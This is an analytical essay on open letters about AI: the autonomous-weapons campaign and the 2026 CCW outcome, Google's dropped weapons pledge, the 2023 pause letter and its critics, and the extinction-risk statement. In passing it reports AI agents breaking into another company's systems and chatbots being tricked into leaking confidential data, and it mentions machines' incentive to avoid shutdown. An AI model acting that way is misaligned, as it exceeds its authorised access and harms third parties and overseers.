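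Stop Killer Robots, originally called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of civil society groups that has campaigned for a treaty since 2013. Its members were mostly experts in law, human rights and disarmament, so a sceptical diplomat could dismiss their fears as science fiction more easily than the fears of researchers who built AI systems. According to Communications of the ACM (2015), Walsh said that he and his colleagues had released the 2015 letter to "help move the UN talks along".

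The campaign circulated its own copies of the 2015 and 2017 letters and kept a running count of signatures. It also publicised Tegmark's remark that the people "building the technology" were saying "they don't want anything to do with this". Peter Asaro, a philosopher active in the campaign, argued for a treaty in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in Scientific American. He began by naming Stephen Hawking, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Noam Chomsky and Daniel Dennett.

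None of those five was an AI researcher in the ordinary sense, although Musk has founded AI companies. In the copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), 2,981 of the 20,171 signatories, about one in seven, worked in AI or robotics. Those researchers were qualified to judge whether such weapons were feasible, but had no special expertise on whether states would obey a ban. They predicted that armies would be able to deploy the weapons "within years, not decades", and they were largely right.

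### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They agreed in December 2016 to set up the expert group that the founders wrote to, and it first met in November 2017.

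By April 2018, 26 countries supported some kind of ban, and the pledge page later listed 30. Supporters of a treaty couldn't outvote the other countries in Geneva, so they also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough but resolutions are not binding. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding agreement by the end of that year.

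The decisive meeting was the convention's review conference in November 2026. The expert group had prepared a draft in September, but American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it. They removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Before the conference opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations.

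*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. It started as a mandate to negotiate a "protocol", which would bind the states that joined it. The protocol then became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", at first with a presumption that it would end up as a protocol, and later without one. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the delegates had deleted the prohibitions and replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate".

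The expert group now has two years to draft a text and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Tegmark complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

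Accounts differ on how much the United States was to blame. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, holds both Russia and the United States responsible. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept. But the United States did not want a binding treaty either, although more than 100 states wanted new law. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the other weapons developers that preferred a non-binding agreement.

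Eleven years after the researchers asked for a ban, a large majority of governments agree that new rules are needed, but there is still no ban. It is hard to say how much the letters contributed to that majority. Governments have also watched drones transform the war in Ukraine, which probably influenced them more than the letters did.

States could write a treaty outside the convention's forum, as they did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued in November that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States probably wouldn't join.

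### Definitions, cheating and rivals

Opponents of a ban object that there is no agreement on what it would cover. The pledge page lists China among the 30 countries that endorse a ban. But in an April 2018 paper for the expert group, China said that one basic characteristic of a lethal autonomous weapon is that it cannot be stopped once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using this definition would forbid almost nothing.

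Stop Killer Robots has responded by proposing to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, prohibit those that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. The first prohibition is more promising because it depends on a fact about the weapon's design, namely whether its software looks for tanks or human bodies. But a missile aimed at a tank also kills the crew. The second prohibition doesn't settle the dispute because "meaningful control" is also undefined.

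Supporters of a ban often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which the 2015 signatories said most physicists had supported. The protocol prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but allows lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even though these can also damage eyes. This is a good answer to the objection about definitions, because the negotiators could point to a purpose for which nobody should build a laser without perfectly defining a dangerous one. They also acted by consensus, under the same convention, before armies had used blinding lasers widely.

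The ban on blinding lasers is a weaker answer to the problem of cheating. An inspector could examine a laser built to blind people, because it is a piece of hardware. But two drones might be identical except that one waits for an operator to approve each attack, and their owner could change that setting just before a battle. Even after an attack, Anews notes, public information does not always show how far humans were involved.

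Tegmark has compared autonomous weapons to biological weapons, which states banned in 1972 without creating a body to check compliance. The ban attached a lasting stigma to germ warfare. But the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which shows that a determined state can hide violations of such a ban.

The hardest objection to answer is that rivals will build the weapons anyway. The 2015 signatories partly agreed, since they thought an arms race "virtually inevitable" once any major power pushed ahead. They replied that the major powers would lose too, because cheap weapons would spread to their enemies. This gives a strong country a reason to want a ban that everybody obeys, but not to obey it first, and terrorists who assemble drones from shop-bought parts won't obey it at all. A treaty could still keep armies from mass-producing such weapons,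 which matters because many guns reach the black market that way.

The ban on blinding lasers offers little reassurance that armies would also give up autonomous weapons, because they lost little by renouncing the lasers. Autonomy is much more useful in war. A drone that finds its own targets keeps going when an enemy jams the radio link that a remotely piloted drone depends on. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign a task to a group of machines instead of piloting each one, although manufacturers there expect people to keep making the decision to strike.

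### Google's change of mind

Google gave competition as a reason when it dropped its own promise not to pursue AI for weapons. It had published that promise in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Its new AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

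The pledge followed about six weeks later. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* lists Google DeepMind first among the organisations that signed, and its three founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg, first among the individuals. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, and many Google engineers also signed, but Google itself is not among the organisations listed.

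On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list of forbidden applications. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles call for respect for widely accepted principles of international law and for "appropriate human oversight", but leave Google to judge what is appropriate.

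In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it chose a version of Google's Gemini as the first model on a new AI platform for its staff. Employees of AI companies wrote a letter in 2026 objecting to military uses of their work.

None of this proves that Google DeepMind has broken the pledge. Google's old clause covered all weapons, including those a human aims and fires, whereas the pledge covers only lethal autonomous ones. Google could therefore help build a remotely piloted armed drone without breaching the pledge. Selling Gemini to the Pentagon would breach it only if the sale amounted to "support" for autonomous weapons, and outsiders can't see enough of what the military does with the model to tell.

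Neither promise gave anyone legal standing to object to the change. Google wrote its principles for itself and could withdraw them by editing a web page. The pledge's signatories made their promise to the public and received nothing in return, so it is not an enforceable contract. FLI could remove a name from its list, and other signatories could complain publicly. Employees had more leverage because they could refuse to do the work or resign, but only by risking their jobs.

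## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked companies to stop training more capable general-purpose AI systems for at least six months. This request was much broader than those in the weapons letters, which concerned one use of AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and its rivals were rushing out products like ChatGPT.

### What the signatories wanted

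"Pause Giant AI Experiments", published on the Future of Life Institute's website, starts by describing an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories to build systems that not even their makers can understand, predict or reliably control. The signatories ask whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take all the jobs, replace humanity or end its control over civilisation. They write "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increase their computing power.

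The letter called for the pause to start immediately, to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Companies could go on selling existing systems, and most AI research could continue.

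The signatories also wanted developers to work with policymakers on at least seven things:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools for recognising synthetic media and tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

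A government could adopt all seven without any pause. Several critics who attacked the pause wanted much the same policies.

### How powerful is "more powerful"?

The signatories give fairly good answers to some of the seven questions for reading an open letter. They ask all AI laboratories to stop certain training runs now, and governments to step in if the laboratories do not.

The letter asks for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work it cites, told Reuters it was unclear what counted. OpenAI had revealed very little about how it built GPT-4, so a rival couldn't easily tell whether a model it was planning would be more powerful. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This is workable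 because a company knows in advance how much computation it plans to use, but learns what the model can do only after training it. However, neither the letter nor FLI's reply gives a figure for the threshold.

Limiting computation is also an imperfect way to limit capability. In *FLI open letter*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, one commenter predicted that companies under such a limit would find ways to get more capability from the same computation. The commenter declined to sign because they wanted powerful AI to arrive later and thought new research was currently bringing it closer.

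The phrase "at least six months" also leaves open when the pause would end. Another commenter refused to sign because the letter seemed to imply that companies could find adequate safety protocols within six months. Someone else pointed out that the words "at least" would allow the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody found such protocols. A six-month pause and an indefinite one are very different policies, and the head of a company would want to know which one she was agreeing to.

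The signatories want systems that follow the protocols to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. In support, a footnote cites an international principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which is a far weaker standard. Regulators approve cars that carry reasonable risks, even though nobody could show that a car is safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter contains no test for either standard.

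The letter does not name anyone to verify the pause, set a penalty for breaking it, or give a deadline after which governments should step in. Bernoff, who analyzes the wording of public documents on his blog, complained about passive sentences that leave out who should do the work, such as the demand that AI research "should be refocused" on making existing systems safer. The letter calls for AI to serve "the clear benefit of all", which seems to mean all people, since the only nonhuman minds it mentions are machines.

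### False names

FLI dates the letter 22 March, but it became public about a week later. At first the web form did not hold new names for review, and pranksters added false signatures for Chinese president Xi Jinping, Bill Gates, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and OpenAI's head Sam Altman, whose own company the letter asked to pause.

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president, told the journalist Brandon Gorrell that the institute had removed the fake signatures of Altman and Gates and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared near the top of the list. FLI stopped displaying new signatures until its staff could check them. By then, several people working in AI had told Gorrell that they were shocked at some of the names and didn't trust any of the list because it was practically impossible to vet.

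FLI could have avoided this by checking names before publishing them. A LessWrong commenter who had helped run an earlier petition said its two organisers read every name before publishing it, which delayed signatures by an hour or two. FLI now does something similar, using e-mail checks and staff review.

Not all the genuine signatories fully agreed with the letter. Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, signed it and then tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but nobody from OpenAI did.

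The public list had over 1,100 names on 29 March (Fortune, 2023) and more than 1,800 two days later. FLI claimed more than 30,000 signatories by September, and fewer than 2,000 people signed between then and August 2026.

### Harms already under way

Some of the angriest critics were researchers whose work FLI had cited. The first paper in the letter's footnotes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), about the risks of building ever larger language models. Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others wrote that paper, and they responded to the letter in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

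In their response to the letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argue that AI companies are already doing harm. They say companies take people's data on a massive scale, exploit workers, spread synthetic media that reproduces old prejudices, and concentrate power in a few hands. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" hides these harms by making the machines look responsible. They see the race between companies as a set of decisions that people make for profit and that the law can change. They want companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for what their products generate. They also want artists, gig workers and the people who filter disturbing content to have a say. They also note that FLI listed eugenics among the technologies that society had paused because of "potentially catastrophic" effects.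 Eugenics did real harm, and they point out that it continues today.

The DAIR statement goes too far in claiming that the letter addresses none of the present harms. The letter's signatories ask for liability and for watermarks, and the statement welcomes the watermarks. But the signatories treat harm mainly as a future problem, and they never mention underpaid workers or artists whose work companies have taken. The pause would not have helped those people either because, as Gebru remarked, GPT-4 already raised many concerns and the signatories were asking only for a halt to whatever came after it.

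FLI replied that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges" and pointed to its support for European AI legislation and for American action against misleading claims about AI. Tegmark defended the citations by saying that citing someone means claiming only that they endorse that particular sentence. This defence doesn't work for Bender, because she rejected the sentence that cited her, which says that systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". She answered that the risks in her paper were never about AI being too powerful. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom FLI also cited, made a similar complaint. She had argued that AI could already worsen threats such as nuclear war without coming near human-level intelligence.

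The critics also assume that attention to distant dangers reduces attention to present ones. Researchers have since tested this assumption in experiments.

### Can anyone contain a language model?

In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton agree with the signatories that misinformation, job losses and safety are three of the main risks of AI, but argue that the signatories focused on the wrong version of each.

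In their response to the letter, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that better text generators will do little to increase misinformation, because propagandists already find it easy to write lies and struggle mainly to spread them. They worry more that ordinary people will trust fluent AI text too much. The news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to shift power from workers to companies well before it replaces all workers, and they suggest taxing AI companies to fund the arts. They also point out that users had already tricked almost every chatbot into leaking confidential details. An attacker who did the same to a personal assistant with access to someone's email could do much more damage.

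Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a pause treats AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning, which governments can contain because few people have the means. Language models are far cheaper to build, and the know-how is widespread. A compressed version of one of Meta's models, roughly as capable as OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 laptop. They would rather regulate each application under product-safety and consumer-protection law.

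Their argument about containment is right about small models but only partly applies to the letter. The signatories wanted to stop only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and nobody could train those on a laptop. However, if techniques keep improving, models that once needed a data centre will be trainable on a desktop computer some years later, and a pause at the frontier can only postpone that.

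They also charge that exaggerating AI's powers helps the companies, which can then advertise their products as almost magical and keep them secret in the name of safety. That may be so, but Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

### Research or products?

Other critics thought slowing AI down was wrong in itself. LeCun and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued this in an online talk to thousands of viewers. VentureBeat covered the talk in *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*, and *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* is an edited transcript.

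LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press, after which, he said, that part of the world became an intellectual backwater. He accepted that governments should regulate products, as they do drugs and aircraft, but thought they should not regulate research. He also thought it was too early to make human-level AI safe because nobody had a blueprint for it, and asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist. Ng added that a better model than GPT-4 would help many people in education and health care, so holding it back would do harm. He also couldn't see how a six-month delay now would help if human-level AI was 50 years away.

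Ng thought that asking competing laboratories to slow down was impractical and that a government ban would be worse. He had earlier called the proposal "a terrible idea" for this reason, according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). He also rejected FLI's comparison with recombinant DNA, saying that an escaped pathogen can't be called back, whereas a government can order a company to shut down its servers. He thought AI could not plausibly escape human control for decades at least. That view has been harder to hold since OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems.

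Later in the talk, LeCun undermined part of his own case by saying that OpenAI no longer did research and only developed products in secret. If that is true, training the successor to GPT-4 would be product development, which he was willing to see governments regulate. The remaining disagreement is about timing. LeCun would wait until a product shows real harm in a small trial and then withdraw it. This approach has worked well for cars, because each crash does limited damage. The signatories wanted controls before training because they feared that some AI systems might do irreversible damage the first time.

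Ng called safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding "constructive proposals". The signatories' list of seven governance measures includes all of these except transparency, and they ask for more transparent systems elsewhere in the letter.

The argument over precedents continued into 2024. At a conference in Cannes, Mark Brakel of FLI again cited human cloning as a technology that humanity had decided to handle carefully. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, replied that a nuclear weapon is one specific application of a wider technology, whereas AI has many applications, according to ITPro Today's *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*. Her distinction is an argument against banning AI as a whole, but a weaker one against the pause, which would have left almost every existing application alone.

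### Thirty years, not six months

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had signed the 2015 letter, complained that the pause was far too short. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives long extracts from his article in *Time*. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities and that learning to make superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Researchers normally learn from failed attempts, but he expected the first failure with superhuman AI to kill everyone.

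Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone may use in training. They would lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. This is better than FLI's fixed threshold, because more efficient algorithms can produce more capable models with the same computing power. He also wrote that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

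Yudkowsky is much clearer than the pause letter about who would have to do what and what would follow a breach. His proposal also gives an idea of what enforcing a halt against an unwilling country might involve. Whether the plan makes sense depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks extinction is. One forum commenter said it made sense for someone like Yudkowsky, who put the risk above 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" for people like the commenter, who put it below 20 per cent. Another noted that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

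### Would six months have helped?

A pause that only postponed the same events would have little point. Its value depends on what people could do with the time and on how much of the delay would last.

The recombinant DNA moratorium is a useful guide to whether six months was long enough. Scientists agreed on containment rules about seven months after Berg's letter, but the official guidelines took another 16 months. So six months might be long enough to agree on rules, but probably not to make anyone follow them. The biologists also had an easier problem, because they already knew how to contain organisms, for example with airlocks. In 2023 nobody had an audit that could prove a language model safe. Companies could have agreed on which dangers to test for and what information to share, but probably not on protocols that met the signatories' standard.

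Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known signatories, told reporters that governments and others needed the time to understand and audit these systems. FLI conceded that its proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped the pause would build the political will for them.

The pause would probably also have delayed progress by less than six months. Suppose a company plans to train one model in June and a larger one in October, and a six-month pause starts in June. During the pause, the company keeps buying chips and its researchers keep testing new methods on small models. In December it skips the June model and trains the larger one, only two months late. The public has then lost the chance to find the smaller model's flaws first. A two-month delay might still be worth having. Perhaps more usefully, the companies would have shown that they could stop together and let outsiders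 check, which would make a longer pause easier to arrange later.

A pause might also have changed which company was ahead. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the threshold singled out OpenAI and gave other companies, including many that employed signatories, time to catch up. A commenter on LessWrong thought this would be dangerous as well as unfair, because a company can slow down later only if it has a clear lead. Tegmark denied that the campaign was aimed at OpenAI and said that Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had no role in drafting it. The Musk Foundation is a major donor to FLI, so the suspicion was natural, but it doesn't affect whether a pause was a good idea.

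FLI also answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, in China or elsewhere. But if rivals can't close the gap in six months, it is optimistic to expect them to agree in that time on how to build AI safely. The investor Daniel Petre asked whether anybody really thought the Chinese would stop. One LessWrong commenter suggested that the Chinese government might want to, because it would need time to learn how to censor chatbots. Neither side could rely on such guesses, so "verifiable" was the most important word in the demand, but FLI never explained how a pause would be verified.

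### What followed

No company stopped training in response, and governments did not impose the moratorium. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (October 2025) reported that Silicon Valley had not heeded the letter.

It is easier to argue that the letter affected public debate, partly because its opponents acknowledged the attention it received. The DAIR statement expressed dismay at the positive coverage. In *Time to push back on AI pessimism*, Ng complained that "AI doomsayers" had captured the popular imagination, though he was writing about more than this letter. According to a LessWrong commenter, the letter was the first headline on a BBC radio news programme. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to campaign for a pause. In the introduction to the *Debate series*, the organiser describes the letter as unlikely to stop anyone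 but says it drew substantial attention to slowing AI as a strategy.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed much more in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), which credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It then listed developments since the letter, namely a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls in which the public was worried about catastrophe.

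All of these came after the letter, but that doesn't show that the letter caused them. The European law was already in draft, and FLI had been supporting it before the letter came out. American politicians had another reason to hold hearings, since they and their voters had spent months trying ChatGPT. The polls could show an effect only if pollsters had asked the same questions shortly before and after the letter. FLI has better evidence of a smaller effect. It said within days that the UN agency UNESCO had used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics.

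Some sympathisers feared that if the letter was ignored, people would learn that they could safely disregard warnings about AI. Potential signatories have shown little sign of this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* presents the Statement on Superintelligence as building on the pause letter. The statement calls for a prohibition with no end date, and more than four times as many people have signed it.

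## The 2023 sentence on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Its signatories asked for much less than those of the pause letter, and they included the heads of three companies to which the pause would have applied.

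### Why one sentence

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, initiated the statement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about what might go wrong and what to do about it. He said in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) that he had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message.

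Some sympathisers had declined to support the pause letter because of its details. The new sentence contains no date, policy or threshold for them to object to. It also gives no probability of extinction, so a researcher who puts the chance at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent can both sign.

In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explain that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They also want to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern, meaning that everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it too. A professor who worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear that her colleagues will think her a crank, and they may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of names solves that problem even if the statement is vague. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out"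 for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private.

The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signatories by e-mail or personal contact.

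### Who signed and who stayed away

More than 350 people had signed by the launch, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Stuart Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig and several professors at Chinese universities. Signatories from outside the field included Bill Gates, the American congressman Ted Lieu and a former president of Estonia. Shiri Dori-Hacohen also signed, although she had complained that the pause letter misused her research.

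Yann LeCun of Meta did not sign. Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". He also told the BBC that the fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends. The 2015 research priorities already contained the reply that almost any task gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. That reply works only if future systems pursue their tasks single-mindedly, and LeCun doubts that anyone would have to build them that way.

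Andrew Ng, another opponent of the pause, responded with a newsletter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* He respected many of the signatories but wanted to discuss realistic risks.

Other absences are harder to interpret than those of LeCun and Ng, who explained why they did not sign. A person who said nothing may have disagreed or may never have seen the invitation. No leader of Meta signed, though one of its research scientists did. CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Elon Musk and the psychologist Gary Marcus had signed the pause letter, but the blog post *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a 'Risk of Extinction'* notes Musk's absence here, and The Decoder's *Existential risk* notes Marcus's.

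### What would a global priority look like?

The sentence commits its signatories to nothing that anyone could check, so Altman and Krueger, who both signed it, can both claim to be acting on it. Altman has gone on building more capable models since he signed. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, demands a global shutdown of advanced AI development by controlling or eliminating the specialised chips, and wants prosecution of the developers to be "on the table".

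The comparison with nuclear war is also loose. The word "alongside" puts the two risks in the same group without saying they are equal, though the press release has the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Someone who thinks nuclear war is ten times more urgent could honestly sign the sentence.

"Global priority" could be defined in measurable terms, such as spending. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected capital spending on AI in the United States alone to exceed $600 billion that year. If companies and governments spent 1 per cent as much on preventing catastrophe, the total would be $6 billion, more than 800 times what the Future of Life Institute awarded in its first round of grants in 2015. Someone would need to audit this spending to catch ordinary product work relabelled as safety.

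Law is probably the better measure of whether governments give AI the same priority as nuclear war and pandemics. Nuclear weapons have a non-proliferation treaty and an agency that sends inspectors. In the week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues proposed a similar international agency for AI, so at least one signatory had a specific institution in mind. Governments have not created it. Pandemics set a lower standard, since governments were badly prepared for COVID-19 despite years of warnings. A politician could therefore do very little about AI and still give it the same priority that pandemics had before 2020.

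### Does talk of extinction distract?

Many critics replied that AI was already doing harm and that the statement would draw attention away from it. A *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hendrycks had anticipated the complaint and wrote in the press release that the world should address misinformation and malicious use as well as extinction. That doesn't prove society will do both, and whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms is partly a question for experiments.

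Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short lead texts about AI destroying humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten all the texts in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in how sensational they were.

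Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

If the critics are right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. These are the changes that Hoes and Gilardi found:

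| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because anyone who runs many tests will get some striking results by luck. Researchers conventionally take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

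Only one of the six changes is a drop, and it narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger study. A rough calculation from that study's unadjusted figures gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in perceived impact, so a small drop is still possible, but one of 0.42 looks unlikely. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

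The experiments are good evidence of the effect of five headlines on a reader's views, but much weaker evidence of the effect of years of coverage. They also don't test the most plausible kind of distraction, which is competition for scarce resources. A reader can rate both dangers as serious, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a minister may have time for only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open. Hoes put her conclusion more cautiously to the University of Zurich than in her article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

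Some evidence suggests that extinction risk attracts less attention than more immediate concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, whereas messages about jobs, relationships and mental health make them more concerned about AI. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a columnist recalls meeting Nate Soares, co-author of a book predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone, but not writing about him because unemployment and the politics of data centres seemed more pressing. This is only one journalist's experience, but it is the opposite of what *Nature*'s editors feared.

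Another version of the complaint, about whose problems count as urgent, can't be answered with a survey of Americans and Britons. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy people in the global North of worrying about future suffering while ignoring existing suffering, and gives misinformation in Kenya as an example.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

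Because it seems odd for the head of a company to warn that his own industry might end humanity, some critics suspected a commercial motive. One they suggested was advertising, which Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised against the pause letter. The other was protection from competitors. A large company may welcome strict rules because it can afford lawyers, audits and licences that would ruin a start-up.

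The second theory had some support in 2023, because Altman had said he favoured requiring makers of the largest models to get a government licence. But he seems to have supported regulation in general more than specific laws. A few days before the statement, he had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law, though he soon took this back.

The bills that followed are a better test, because companies had to take a position on specific clauses. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Start-ups could hardly afford to train such models, so the bill mostly did not apply to them. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Google also objected,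 as did Meta, whose leaders had not signed the statement. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which became law. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 and asked the governor to let companies meet California's requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements.

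This record counts against the theory that the companies wanted tough rules to crush their rivals, since two of the three whose heads signed resisted the toughest rules proposed. It supports a simpler criticism, that executives found it easy to call extinction risk a global priority but became reluctant when a legislature proposed to make it one. This wasn't strictly inconsistent, since Altman signed as an individual, and someone can believe in a risk and still think a particular bill is bad. But the sentence left companies free to oppose every bill, so it gives the public little reason to trust them.

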